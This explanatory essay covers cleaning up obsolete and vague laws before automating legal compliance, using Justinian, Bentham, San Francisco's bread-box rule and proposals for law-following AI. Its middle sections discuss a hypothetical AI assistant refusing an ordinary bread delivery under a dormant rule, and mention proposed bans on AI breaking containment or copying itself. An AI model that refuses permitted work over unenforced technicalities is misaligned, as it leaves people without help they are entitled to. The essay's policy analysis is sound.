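# Cleaning Up Legal Codes Before Automating Compliance

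## What the proposal is and where it comes from

Automated compliance means software that checks or ensures that an action obeys the law, with no person judging each case. Tax-return programs already do this in one area of law, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could extend it to many more. All such software starts from existing law, which usually consists of statutes passed over many decades. Some of those statutes no longer have any effect, and others are too vague for a machine to apply. One proposal is for governments to repeal obsolete laws, define vague terms and add missing rules before automating compliance. Emperors and philosophers had much the same ambition to clean up the law long before there were computers.

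### The legal vocabulary

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. A regulation is a rule that a government agency makes under powers that a statute grants. Case law is the set of rules that judges build up by deciding disputes, and much of it is called common law in England and the countries that adopted its legal system. CALI's *Constitutions and Statutes*, a law-school text, explains that in the United States a valid statute prevails over a case-made rule on the same problem. Courts still decide what the statute's words mean. To repeal a law is to end its force by passing another one.

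Codification means collecting the laws in force and restating them in one place, arranged by subject. The result is called a legal code. A code rarely holds all the law. The United States Code contains the general and permanent federal statutes, but no agency regulations, court decisions, treaties or state laws, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *About the Office and the United States Code*. A program that held the entire Code would still lack the agency rules that a bank or a factory has to follow. The Code also keeps changing. Over a recent 20-year span, each two-year Congress enacted more than 6,900 pages of new public laws on average, according to the same office's *About Classification of Laws to the United States Code*, though only the general and permanent parts go into the Code.

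### One rule, two kinds of automation

Take an invented rule: "A landlord must return the tenant's deposit promptly after the tenancy ends." Suppose a tenancy ended on 1 March and the landlord returned the deposit on 25 March.

One way to automate this is an encoded rule, which is a legal rule rewritten as a program that gives the same answer for the same facts. A programmer who tries to encode the landlord's duty gets this far:

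```
complies if prompt(date_ended, date_returned)
```

Now `prompt` needs a definition, and the statute offers none. The programmer can put in 14 days, or 30, and has then made a rule that no legislature voted for. Or the program can stop and ask a person, and then a person is judging the case after all. If the statute reads "within 30 days" instead, the difficulty goes away:

```
complies if date_returned - date_ended <= 30
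```

The landlord took 24 days and complied, and every run of the program will give that answer.

The other way is to give a language model the legal text and the facts and ask for a verdict. The model will return one even if the deadline in the text is "promptly". It may draw on how courts have treated the word in similar disputes and find that 24 days is prompt enough. A second model, or the same model given the facts in a different order, may return the opposite verdict, and nothing in the statute shows which is right. If the deadline is "within 30 days", the model only has to count the days, and anyone can check the count.

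Even with the number, somebody still has to know whether a cheque in the post on day 30 counts as returned. The number also has a drawback, since a landlord who could easily have paid on day two may now keep the money for a month.

Programmers have encoded law by hand since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) traces this work from there to newer tools such as Catala and OpenFisca, and to PolicyEngine-US, whose maintainers keep several years of US tax rules current by hand. Tax is a common subject because its rules are mostly calculation and contain fewer open-textured terms (words like "promptly", whose exact meaning the law leaves to judgement), as *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a paper on Dutch insolvency law, points out. *Law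 at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators make the same distinction, holding that only prescriptive rules are easy to encode and that a provision calling for judgement needs a human decision-maker.

Getting a machine to do the encoding was hard until recently. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) recounts an early attempt to parse tax law automatically, which found that the complexity of meaning could "overwhelm" the parsers of the day. Language models now translate statutes into Prolog, Catala and Python, so the two forms of automation have begun to merge. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends a pipeline in which language models translate the law into code, formal systems verify the translation and people adjudicate. In the system described in *Machina Pauliana*, a logical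 solver does the main reasoning and a language model handles the open-textured terms, guided by past judgments. In either design "promptly" is still a weak spot, but a smaller one, because the designers know exactly where it is in the program.

### Three steps, and who has argued for them

The first step of the proposal is to repeal obsolete provisions, which no longer do what a legislature enacted them to do because a later law superseded them, a court struck them down, or the thing they regulated no longer exists. A lawyer in the field knows to skip these provisions, but software may well apply them, so their build-up, called code rot, matters more when compliance is automated. The second step is to define vague terms, as in the deposit example. The third is to enact rules for situations that existing law does not cover, because software with no rule to check against will pass almost anything.

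The writers closest to this programme each argue for part of it. Johnston (2023) makes the most ambitious argument. In *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, he holds that effective legal systems are the best way to make AI systems safe, better than having them learn values by watching people, whose conduct is often inconsistent and sometimes dangerous. He adds that anyone can read the law, whereas nobody can reliably read the rules a neural network has learned.

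In Johnston's plan, societies would begin by applying their existing law to AI systems as it applies to people. He would add rules like the three Etzioni proposed in 2017: an AI system is subject to all the laws that bind its human operator, it must disclose that it is not human, and it may not keep or reveal confidential information without approval from the source. Societies would at first keep their existing systems for making and enforcing law. Continual improvement would follow, and Johnston wants this work to take priority over further AI development and other AI safety research. He would therefore let AI systems start following the legal code before it is cleaned up, but hold back the development of more capable systems.

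The improvements themselves are much less clear. Johnston lists nine qualities that better law would have, including "robust", "fair" and "enforced", but says the improvements are "mostly beyond the scope" of his paper. He is most specific about new rules, which belong to the third step. These might include limits on the wealth and power that any agent may accumulate, cooling-off periods so that slower humans can keep up with faster machines, and bans on AI systems hacking, breaking out of a contained environment or copying themselves beyond narrow limits.

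If anything, Johnston's main recommendation for existing law works against the second step. He would give each area of law a core of stated values, which would override any detailed rule that conflicted with it. Tax law, for instance, would open with the purpose of taxes and the importance of paying fair shares. He means this to close loopholes, and it might, but "fair share" is much vaguer than "promptly". A program that had to let it override the detailed rules would be harder to write, and its answers would be harder to predict. This worries Johnston less than it would a programmer, because he expects machines to read the law in words. In 2023 he judged language models nearly capable of understanding vast bodies of law, and concluded that a wholesale switch to law written as code "may not be necessary". His evidence for the larger claim is mostly the historical point that law has held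 human societies together for thousands of years. That is some reason to want AI systems to obey the law, but it gives very little indication of which provisions they would have trouble with.

Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford, has worked on the code that Johnston thinks unnecessary. *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (Genesereth, 2021) defines computational law as the branch of legal informatics that deals with automating legal reasoning. It describes the field's most immediate use as compliance management, meaning systems that assess, facilitate or enforce compliance with rules. His usual example is TurboTax, the American tax program. Another is Portico, a prototype that checks a building design against planning rules and can explain a rejection by comparing the building's shadow line with the one the rules allow.

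Genesereth prefers to write rules in logic because a system can use the same rule to check compliance, plan and explain the result, while an ordinary program would need separate code for each. Suppose managers and their subordinates may not share an office. If John manages Ken and both sit in room 22, the system detects the violation. Given only that John manages Ken, it can use the same rule to propose rooms that keep them apart. Genesereth imagines such systems as a friendly "cop in the backseat" that tells a driver about speed limits and U-turns before the driver breaks a rule.

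In 2021 Genesereth thought it impractical to have machines interpret legal text directly, for two reasons. The first was that language software was unreliable. A colleague following a Rossini opera in machine translation had seen the line "Dunkin Donuts indeed". Software has since improved, but the second reason, that sentences can have more than one meaning, still holds. "There is a girl in the room with a telescope" has two readings, however good the software is. Lawyers would call that wording ambiguous. They would call wording vague if it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Genesereth's example of vagueness is the classroom rule "No vehicles in the park", which doesn't settle whether it covers a skateboard, a baby stroller or a helicopter hovering at ten feet. He notes that legislators sometimes leave such terms open on purpose so that they can compromise and leave the hard question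 to regulators and courts. He would automate the law as it stands, including its flaws.

The plainest argument for the first step appears in an opinion piece, *Peter Thiel-backed entrepreneur says DOGE should use AI to ‘refactor’…* (D’Souza, 2024). *Fortune* published it in December 2024, just after the announcement of a US Department of Government Efficiency. D'Souza, an entrepreneur who runs a sports venture called the Enhanced Games, borrowed the term "refactor" from software engineering, where it means restructuring a program's code without changing what the program does. He would have AI search billions of words of court proceedings, filings and agency rulings for statutes and regulations that nobody cites, the "dead code" of the law. Because a dormant law may still matter, legal scholars, lawmakers and practitioners would then review each flagged provision.

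The analogy with refactoring is loose, because refactoring preserves a program's behaviour, while repealing a valid provision changes the law, even if the provision has long gone uncited. A rule may also produce no court cases because everyone obeys it. D'Souza treats the US Code and the Code of Federal Regulations as interchangeable, although Congress repeals statutes and agencies withdraw most regulations. He calls the method apolitical because it is computational, and he reports no trial of it.

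### The older ambition

In February 528 the emperor Justinian appointed ten men to combine three earlier collections of imperial laws, and the enactments that had followed them, into a single code. In his order, the *First Preface* in S. P. Scott's 1932 translation, he told them to leave out laws that repeated or contradicted one another or had fallen into disuse, change the wording where convenient and make the meaning clearer. In December 530 he gave one of the ten, Tribonian, the harder job of revising the writings of the Roman jurists, expert opinions that had accumulated over centuries. His instructions to Tribonian, *The Digest. First Preface*, cover all three steps of the modern proposal, which are to remove what was superfluous or disused, correct what was badly worded and "supply what is lacking".

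Tribonian's team finished in three years. By Justinian's own figures, in *The Digest. Third Preface*, they reduced almost 2,000 volumes and three million lines to 150,000 lines, a cut of 95 per cent. These are a ruler's boasts about his own project, but he admitted that something valuable might have been left out, and thought that acceptable in return for removing so many useless laws. He also tried to protect the new text from additions. He banned commentaries on it, made citing the old books in court punishable as forgery, and required new questions to be sent to the emperor. But his own later decisions and enactments soon put the first edition of the Code out of date, and in 534 he replaced it with a second, as *The Code. Third Preface* records.

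English reformers disagreed about how much of the law to change. In the early 1600s, Francis Bacon wanted Parliament to repeal dead statutes, reduce excessive penalties and merge the remaining statutes by subject, but leave the common law alone. Lieberman (2009), in *The Challenge of Codification in English Legal History*, contrasts this with the plan of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who by the mid-1780s had worked out a "pannomion", or complete body of law. Bentham's plan would change the law's content as well as its form, and turn all the common law into legislation. He also coined the word "codification", according to Masferrer (2019), in *French Codification and “Codiphobia” in Common Law Traditions*. Bentham promoted his scheme to many countries, and the AIM25 archive catalogue lists among his papers an 1811 draft letter offering President James Madison a complete code for the United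 States.

Bentham complained that people learned what the common law required only after they had broken it. Judges made law, he wrote, "just as a man makes laws for his dog", by punishing the dog after it misbehaves and leaving it to work out the rule. Genesereth's "cop in the backseat" would address the same complaint with a machine. Bentham instead proposed a text that people could read without a lawyer, with the reasons for each enactment printed after it, according to the summary of his codification writings in *The Collected Works of Jeremy Bentham* (1998). Those reasons would serve some of the purpose Johnston intends for his stated values, but Bentham tied each reason to a particular rule.

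A permanent staff in Washington has done a modest version of this job since the 1970s. Under the U.S. Code's *§285b. Functions* (2023), the Office of the Law Revision Counsel must restate federal statutes one title, or subject division, at a time, removing ambiguities and contradictions, and must recommend obsolete provisions for repeal. According to its web page *Positive Law Codification*, the office aims to do this without changing what the law means. That would seem to rule out replacing "promptly" with "within 30 days", since the new wording changes what people have to do. The work is slow even within those limits. By January 2026, Congress had enacted 27 of the Code's 54 titles as law in their own right, covering about a quarter of the whole Code, according to the office's slides, also called *Positive Law Codification* (2026). At least one of the 27, the armed forces title, was enacted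 in 1956, before the office existed.

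## Whether the law must be cleaned first

A government that insisted on a clean code before automating anything would wait for decades at the pace of the Office of the Law Revision Counsel. Johnston would have AI systems obey existing law in the meantime. Other writers would have machines follow selected laws, weigh them, or interpret them as a lawyer would. Most of the disagreement is about dormant laws, which are still valid although nobody has enforced them for a long time.

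### A rule about bread boxes

Sections 434 and 435 of the San Francisco Health Code are a good example. They require every bakery, store, shop or stand that receives or delivers bread to have a wooden box for it. The box must be made of clear pine, with at least two coats of paint on the outside, four iron legs two inches high, and a sloping lid that locks at the front. All bread must go into the box on delivery.

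*Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists this rule among the laws that remain in force although officials stopped enforcing them long ago. The rule survived a 362-page clean-up ordinance, which the city's supervisors passed 7 to 4 in July 2026, according to the local news site Mission Local (2026).

Much of the rule would be easy to encode:

```
complies if wood = "clear pine"
        and outside_coats >= 2
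        and length >= 20 and width >= 15 and height >= 18
        and iron_legs = 4 and leg_height = 2
        and lid_locks_at_front
```

This rule has no vague words like "promptly" to slow a programmer down. It makes sense to start with the most precise rules in the Health Code because they are the easiest to automate, and a programmer who did so would reach this one early. But a rule can be precise even if nobody wants it anymore.

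Two parts of the rule are harder. A bigger box must keep the same proportions "in the main", which is vague. The sentence about where the box goes is ambiguous because it seems to lack a conjunction. It has an instruction to keep the box outside the shop, then a mention that the shop is closed between 6 in the evening and 8 in the morning, then an instruction to keep the box inside. The closing hours could apply to the first instruction, so that the box stands outside overnight to catch early deliveries, or to the second, so that it comes indoors. The first reading better explains why the box has a lock.

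### The case for cleaning first

At present the rule does almost no harm, because no inspector minds if a café takes its bread in plastic trays. Ho and colleagues point out that the time and interest officials have for enforcement limit how much law actually binds people. These limits filter the legal code, although no legislature designed them to.

Software has no such filter unless somebody builds one, and it can check every rule against every delivery at very little cost. An automated inspector loaded with the whole Health Code would probably cite most of the supermarkets and corner shops in San Francisco. An AI assistant required to obey the whole code when ordering bread for a café would have to refuse the trays.

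Courts are unlikely to remove dormant laws. Under a doctrine called desuetude, a court may treat a long-dormant law as void, but Ho and colleagues report that American courts have generally avoided it and left repeal to legislatures. So a machine that treats a dormant rule as binding is usually right about the law. This is the strongest argument for cleaning up the law first, because better AI would only apply the bread-box rule more reliably.

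Dormant laws already cause some trouble without automation. Ho and colleagues cite prosecutors who revived old statutes for idiosyncratic or political purposes. They also quote the legal scholar Newman Baker, who complained in 1939 that police were bewildered by their own criminal codes and that citizens were learning which laws they could safely disobey. Automation would make old laws easier to revive. An official with a grudge against a particular shop now has to know that the box rule exists. With a good search tool, that official could list every forgotten rule the shop is breaking.

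Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, encountered a version of this argument in 2022, when he proposed law-following AI. He defined it as an AI system designed to comply rigorously with "some defined set of human-originating rules" (quoted in Nay 2023, *Law Informs Code*). The system would interpret those rules as lawyers do and assume that they applied to it as they would to a human.

A critic replied that most law is badly thought out and badly written. The critic argued that enforcing a foolish law may eventually anger enough people to get it repealed, but unenforced ones pile up indefinitely. Some laws are also deliberately far too broad, so that police can choose whom to arrest. The critic's example was a ban on psychoactive substances that, read literally, covered almost every chemical.

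If the critic is right about how repeal works, the unenforced laws in a code are probably worse than the rest, because nobody has had much reason to complain about them. A machine that followed the entire code would then follow many rules that would have been repealed if they had been enforced.

O'Keefe answered that he had never meant AI systems should follow all laws. Somebody would have to think carefully about which ones a system should follow, and the answer might differ between systems. He argued that the critic, to defeat the idea, would need to show that the laws worth following were too few or too unimportant to bother with. He also thought the complaint about bad law was overstated, and guessed that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it.

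That last guess seems right, but he concedes a lot in his reply. He accepts that an AI system should not simply follow the law as it stands, and he leaves whoever defines the set to sort good rules from bad.

The critic's point about anger can also be used to argue against cleaning up the law first. If enforcement gets foolish laws repealed, machines that flagged every violation would add the missing pressure to repeal them. A city could run an automated checker on its shops for a few months without issuing fines, see which rules almost everybody breaks, and repeal the ones it no longer wants. That would be cheaper than having lawyers guess in advance which rules to repeal. But if the city issued fines during the trial, every café would have to pay them while the city learned which rules to repeal.

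### What waiting would cost

Cleaning up a legal code after a single reform can take decades. In the late 1990s, California's legislature reorganised the state's trial courts, which made hundreds of statutes obsolete. It gave the California Law Revision Commission, a team of legal experts, until 1 January 2002 to report on what to remove. The commission delivered the first part of its recommendations that March and asked for more time. It delivered the ninth part in August 2022, more than twenty years after the original deadline. Ho and colleagues, who describe the case, blame the complexity of the code rather than the commission.

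A code also starts to decay again as soon as someone cleans it. In 2014 Congress abolished 48 of the reports it required from federal agencies and created 70 new ones. Requiring a clean code first could therefore delay automation indefinitely.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) objects on principle to waiting for the law to be cleaned up. He wants developers to use legal rules, concepts and methods of interpretation to guide how AI systems behave. To the objection that law is flawed, he replies that flawed law should be reformed for everyone, and that its flaws are no reason for AI to follow different rules from people. He adds that some set of norms has to guide an AI system, and that the alternatives to law are harder to apply and less legitimate.

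Boeglin's reply is persuasive for laws that are merely bad. An unfair tax rule is equally unfair whether an accountant or a program applies it, so automation is no special reason to fix it. But the reply is much less persuasive for the bread-box rule, which people don't follow now because officials don't enforce it. An AI system that did follow it would be following a different rule from everyone else, which is the inequality Boeglin wants to avoid.

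He also considers the objection that law is too inconsistent to guide a machine, and answers that inconsistency is often a greater obstacle to understanding the law's broad purposes than to applying it in particular cases. Ho and colleagues describe a conflict in California that is evidence against this. Courts have read the state's environmental review statute as requiring the fullest possible protection for the environment. The state's Housing Accountability Act requires that the approval of housing be given the fullest possible weight, but it also preserves cities' duties under the environmental statute. Builders and cities are unsure how the two fit together. A program deciding whether a city could hold up a particular block of flats would also have to treat the question as unsettled, because neither statute overrides the other.

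Boeglin considers two further objections that affect how much law must change first. One is that law is incomplete, since it forbids some actions without choosing among the rest. He expects AI systems to act almost always as somebody's agent, so the system could leave the remaining choices to that person. The other is that lawmakers wrote the rules with humans in mind. For instance, human agents must avoid conflicts of interest because they may be tempted to serve themselves, but an AI system might have no self-interest. Boeglin replies that its developer certainly does, so the rule may still be useful. He accepts that some legal concepts may fit AI badly. That is a reason to amend particular rules before machines follow them, but a much weaker one than the existence of dormant laws.

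### Obeying only a chosen set of laws

O'Keefe and three co-authors developed his proposal in "Law-Following AI", a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. His original sketch included a simple procedure, which Boeglin reproduces. If an action is clearly illegal, the system does not take it. If the action may be illegal, the system gives all the relevant facts to a human or AI legal adviser, whom O'Keefe calls the Counselor. The system then weighs the likely legal consequences against the benefit to the person it works for. If there is no legal problem, it goes ahead.

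Suppose the café's assistant uses this procedure and the chosen set includes the bread-box rule. Accepting bread in plastic trays is clearly illegal on the face of section 434, so the assistant refuses the delivery without reaching the Counselor. It would accept the bread if the set left that rule out.

For a general-purpose assistant, it would be fairly easy to agree on a short list of serious laws, such as those against violence, fraud and computer hacking. The list would leave out minor rules, such as those about bread boxes. Choosing which laws to include is harder for software built solely to check that a food business obeys the food rules.

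San Francisco's other bread rules show why. A shop that sells bread more than 48 hours old must label it as such, with an exception for Sundays and holidays. Many customers would still welcome that label. Another rule forbids bakers and bread sellers from knowingly disposing of wholesome bread for anything except human consumption until five days after baking. Read literally, it would stop a bakery from composting yesterday's loaves. The software company would have to decide whether that rule is an outdated nuisance or a useful measure against waste, which is a question of policy.

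Even laws that sound silly need some care. In 2026, San Francisco supervisor Wong announced a contest to find the city's worst rules. KTVU's *Supervisor Wong announces contest to identify San Francisco's 'dumbest laws'* reports two of Wong's examples. One bans carrying bread through the streets in an uncovered basket. The other lets families keep two female goats without a stable permit. If a programmer leaves out the goat exemption but keeps the general permit requirement, the software will flag families who have done nothing wrong.

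Whoever chooses the set therefore has to read each rule, work out what it does and decide whether it should be kept. This is most of the work of cleaning the code, but nobody votes on the result. Choosing the set also weakens a main argument for having AI follow the law. Nay prefers law to the ethical views of AI developers because a democratic process produced it, while the developers' views have no comparable authority. If developers choose which laws count, their own views again shape what the AI does.

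A legislature or regulator could choose the set instead, which would answer most of that objection. This might be easier than repeal, since nobody's legal rights would change and officials could correct a mistake by putting a rule back. But the café would then have two lists of rules to deal with, because its software would accept the plastic trays even though section 434 still made them unlawful.

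### Weighing laws by penalty and enforcement

Boeglin's proposal would avoid the need for a list. He accepts that the United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions and that no person can obey them all. He suggests that AI systems be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", a distinction he borrows from Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law. They would focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. Like people, they might sometimes decide that the best course of action involves a little legal risk.

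The bread-box rule fails this test because nobody enforces it. Sections 434 and 435 do not set a penalty, although a nearby section on adulterated food carries a fine of up to $500 or six months in jail. The assistant takes the bread and the café opens on time, without any action by a legislature. Of the ways to automate an uncleaned code, this approach is the closest to how people already behave.

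It also copies faults in people's behavior. *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), a well-known case on selective enforcement, concerned a San Francisco ordinance that required a permit for laundries in wooden buildings. Officials had enforced it against Chinese owners. A system trained on the city's enforcement records would have learned that the ordinance mattered for Chinese laundries and that others could safely ignore it. The critic of O'Keefe's proposal gave the more recent example of loitering laws that police use only against homeless people they dislike.

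Enforcement records can also make a well-obeyed law look dead, as D'Souza's search for uncited statutes can. If software prevents most violations of a rule, there will be few enforcement actions to record, and the rule will start to look dormant. Officials can also change their minds. If San Francisco began to enforce the box rule tomorrow, the café could hardly defend itself by saying that its assistant had found no recent prosecutions.

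This is in some tension with another part of Boeglin's article. He criticises the legal scholar Bryan Casey's prediction that companies would design robots to minimise their legal liability and not to behave morally, which he thinks leaves too little room for ethics. Yet a system that chooses its laws based on penalties and enforcement makes much the same calculation as Casey's robots, at least until some other standard applies.

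How much these faults matter depends on what the software is for. Boeglin limits his proposal to an AI system's own conduct, and does not offer it as a way to settle disputes that bind other people. An assistant deciding whether to accept some bread can reasonably ignore a tiny legal risk. But if a program that certifies Health Code compliance passes a bakery's plastic trays because nobody will object, its users will think the trays are lawful when the program has only assessed the risk of getting caught. It would do better to report, as a decent lawyer would, that the trays are unlawful and that the city has not enforced the rule for as long as anyone can tell.

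### Letting models interpret the text as it stands

Another possibility is to leave the text alone and rely on language models to interpret it. Nay gives the best reason for this. Nobody can write an if-then rule in advance for every situation an AI system will meet, and legislators have always had the same problem. They deal with it partly by using standards, such as "reasonable", that people can extend to cases nobody foresaw. Nay wants AI to learn how lawyers and courts do this. In his view, a vague term can be useful to a machine, and replacing it with a number might make it less helpful in unfamiliar cases.

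Boeglin adds that courts have argued over "reasonableness" so often that an AI system has many examples to learn from. He also expects lawyers to agree about what is legal more than people agree about what is ethical. As evidence, he notes that appeal courts affirm more than 90 per cent of the federal district court decisions they review. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because appeal courts often defer to the judge below.

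This approach has the least to work with when a law is dormant. Since nobody enforces the bread-box rule, there is little reason to expect court decisions about whether the box belongs indoors at night, or how far a bigger box may stray from the standard proportions. A model has to decide from the text and common sense, which it might do quite well. But dormant laws lack the advantage that Nay and Boeglin describe, a long record of people applying the law to real disputes.

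The model also has to check other codes that could affect the rule. In section 113705 of the *California Retail Food Code* (2020), the California Legislature declared that public health requires uniform statewide health and sanitation standards for retail food facilities. If those standards displace San Francisco's rule, the rule is obsolete rather than dormant, and the plastic trays are lawful. Ho and colleagues treat the rule as current law, and a model that had only the city's Health Code would have no basis for questioning that. A model with both codes would have to determine how they fit together, a kind of question people usually take to court.

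Recent tests of language models on statutes give mixed results. Ho and colleagues report that an AI tool misread statutory text in a pilot at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The pilot, which became public in 2025, was part of an effort to cut federal regulations. An employee said the tool flagged some wording as going beyond the statute when the wording was correct. An agency that trusted the tool could have thrown out a sound rule.

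Better tools reduce this kind of error. Stanford RegLab (2025), a research group that works with governments, tested STARA, a system it built for searching statutes. With STARA, leading language models were up to three times as accurate on complex statutory research as a general-purpose AI system. One reason to expect this gain is that a provision's meaning often depends on definitions and cross-references elsewhere in the code, which a purpose-built tool can supply. Such a tool would help a model find the bread-box rule and the state food code together, but a high score on finding provisions does not show that the model can decide which one prevails.

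For vague wording, consistency is the bigger worry. Boeglin cites Jonathan Choi's December 2025 paper, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, which documents that models judge cases inconsistently. He also cites James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, who argued in 2026 that language models have limited value for legal interpretation. By contrast, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman found in 2024 that models showed promise in interpreting disputed contracts. Boeglin thinks AI does not yet outperform skilled lawyers at interpretation but can correctly apply the law in many real situations.

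In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a later case he asked three models whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom could compare the answers with his own view and the lawyers' arguments. An automated inspector would work without a judge to make that comparison. If it passed a slightly narrow bread box in one shop and failed an identical box next door, the owners would have good reason to complain, even if each answer was defensible on its own.

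Models have improved a great deal since the housing pilot, and such improvement tends to eliminate plain misreadings. Disagreement over "in the main" will probably last longer, because the text does not settle what the phrase means.

### Cleaning one area at a time

A government could also clean up each area of law just before automating it. If San Francisco wanted software to inspect bakeries, its lawyers would first review the rules on bread. They could recommend that the supervisors repeal the box rule, keep the 48-hour label and decide what to do about compost. The review might take a few days, and the city wouldn't have to decide whether to keep unrelated rules, such as its vaudeville regulations.

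This keeps the choice with elected officials, limits the delay, and means that the people who clean the rules know what the software needs. RegLab's work with San Francisco's City Attorney was similarly selective. It started with the reports that the city's laws require, which may be why the bread box provision was left unchanged.

Areas of law do not have clear boundaries. Ho and colleagues note that duties to report to Congress appear in 50 titles of the United States Code, and that more than two-thirds of federal criminal provisions are outside the title on crime, so cleaning only that title would miss most of them. The bread-box rule has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its validity may depend on a state food code that San Francisco cannot amend.

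The makers of compliance software for a single field of law know roughly which rules it will apply, so they can hold back any rule whose status is in doubt until a lawyer has checked it. For such software, it is reasonable to require cleaning before that field is automated, but not before any automation begins.

A general-purpose assistant works across many areas of law, so it cannot wait for one area to be cleaned up before it starts. In a single morning at the café it might order bread, pay wages, file a tax return and answer a letter from the landlord. Only some of the law on those subjects will be in good order. Until legislatures clean up the rest, the assistant will need a short list of laws it must never break and a person it can ask about doubtful rules, such as the one about the pine box.

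## Listing the law in force and finding what is obsolete

A city that wants to review its bread rules before automating bakery inspections must first find them all. It needs what lawyers call a statutory survey, a list of every provision in a code that fits a stated description, such as "creates a crime" or "regulates bread". Making one is harder than it sounds. Two American attempts, by capable people with plenty of time, failed to produce a complete list, even though neither team had to work out which provisions were obsolete.

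### Two lists that nobody finished

In 1973 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights decided to survey how federal law treated women. It hired two lawyers, Brenda Feigen-Fasteau and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who was then a professor at Columbia Law School and later a Supreme Court justice. Fifteen Columbia students worked with them.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Sex Bias in the U.S. Code* (1977) describes how a Justice Department computer searched the Code for 59 words, including "wife", "widow", "seaman" and "pregnancy", and printed more than 800 sections. Researchers read these sections alongside court decisions and legislative history, and sorted them into three groups. Some mentioned sex unnecessarily, using "father" or "mother" where "parent" would do. In others, a definition elsewhere in the Code cancelled the apparent difference. The rest treated men and women differently. Researchers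 had to read beyond the printed section to tell the second group from the third.

The researchers later noticed that their word list lacked "he", "she", "his", "her", "grandmother" and many longer words that contain "man" or "woman". A better list would have fixed that, but it would still have missed laws that discriminate without mentioning sex. For example, Congress kept women out of combat at the time, so a rule that favoured officers with combat experience for promotion would have held women back without using any of the 59 words. The Commission called its survey "extensive, but not exhaustive" and hoped that the Justice Department, which had begun a broader study, would do better.

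In the early 1980s, Justice Department lawyers tried to count the federal crimes by going through the whole Code, then 23,000 printed pages, page by page. The Heritage Foundation's *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes* links the count to an effort to pass a new federal criminal code. After two years, the lawyers estimated that there were about 3,000 crimes. Ronald Gainer, the official in charge, said later that a person could have "died and resurrected three times" and still be looking for the answer. The Library of Congress (2013) calls the project a failed attempt, but also the most exhaustive one.

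Reading every page avoids the problem of missing words, but the reader must still decide what counts as one crime. In two invented examples, one statute punishes anyone who commits theft, burglary or fraud in a post office, and the other punishes anyone who imports, stores or sells blended turpentine. Under the department's method, as described in *Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022), the first would count as three crimes because theft, burglary and fraud were all crimes at common law. The second would count as one. Another lawyer could reasonably count three in each, which would raise the total without any change in the law.

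Later researchers mostly avoided this problem by counting the sections that create at least one crime. A list of those sections is also more useful for automation, because a programmer needs to know where the rules are but doesn't need the exact number of crimes.

### Why keyword search misses provisions

In 1998 the American Bar Association decided it could not afford to repeat the page-by-page count. Instead, it searched a legal database for forms of "fine" and "imprison" and found 1,020 sections and subsections that created crimes.

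Canaparo and colleagues checked how well such words identify crimes. Of 100 random sections of the Code that contained a form of "fine", only 28 created a crime. One of the others allowed a commission at the Capitol to accept works of fine art, and another set a civil fine for ships' officers who failed to hand over a list of their foreign crew. "Violate" was less reliable, with seven crimes in 100 sections.

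The researchers then tried longer phrases, such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and settled on 12. Of 100 random sections that contained at least one of the phrases, 98 created a crime. Of 100 sections without any of the phrases, none did. Using the phrases, the researchers found 1,510 sections in the 2018 edition of the Code. They warned that they might have missed some, because Congress has no standard way of writing "it is a crime to do X".

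The earlier study had missed many sections. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues later found 514 more using STARA, the statute-searching system from Stanford's RegLab. Some of these may be newer than the 2018 edition, but by the earlier study's figures the total had been growing by only about nine sections a year, so new laws would explain perhaps fifty of them.

A check of 100 sections found none of them, which could easily happen by chance. The Code had 48,367 sections, and about 46,900 contained none of the 12 phrases. If 514 of those (1.1 per cent) created crimes, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about one time in three. The researchers would have needed a sample of about 270 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Any check for gaps in a list that relies on a small sample has the same problem, because gaps are usually rare.

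Longer lists of phrases would help, but people are bad at guessing how others will word things. Ho and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which keyword searches found only 20 per cent of the relevant documents for this reason. The problem is worse in statutes because one rule is often spread over several places. One section may set a duty, a definition forty pages away may determine who it applies to, and a third section may supply the penalty.

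### How STARA searches a code

Surani and colleagues illustrate this with a paragraph from a federal law on development finance. It begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved or additional costs incurred" and later mentions the transfer of agencies to "the Corporation". The paragraph contains no instruction. A reader who saw it alone could not tell what it was for or whether it required a report to Congress.

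STARA first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each one's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters, sections and paragraphs. The official files for the United States Code already mark this structure, but for San Francisco's codes STARA has to recognise it from patterns in the numbering. STARA then joins small units and divides large ones to get pieces of roughly 1,000 words. The researchers had found that pieces under 100 words often gave a language model too little context, while pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for it to handle reliably.

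Next, the system attaches what a reader would need to understand each piece: the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, any proviso that follows, and the lead-in, meaning the opening words of a sentence that a numbered list completes. For the finance paragraph, the important addition is the lead-in, which requires the President to send committees of Congress a reorganisation plan within 120 days of 5 October 2018. The paragraph is an item in that plan. The definitions identify the Corporation and the committees. A more ordinary AI search, which fetches passages that look relevant and gives them to a language model, supplied the neighbouring paragraphs but left out the lead-in.

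This preparation happens before anybody asks a question. The user then describes what to look for and which details to extract, and a language model expands the description into a set of criteria. Writing the description can take some work. For a list of the city's commissions, San Francisco's lawyers used a definition that covered boards, councils, task forces and working groups, with exceptions for bodies such as the committees of the Board of Supervisors.

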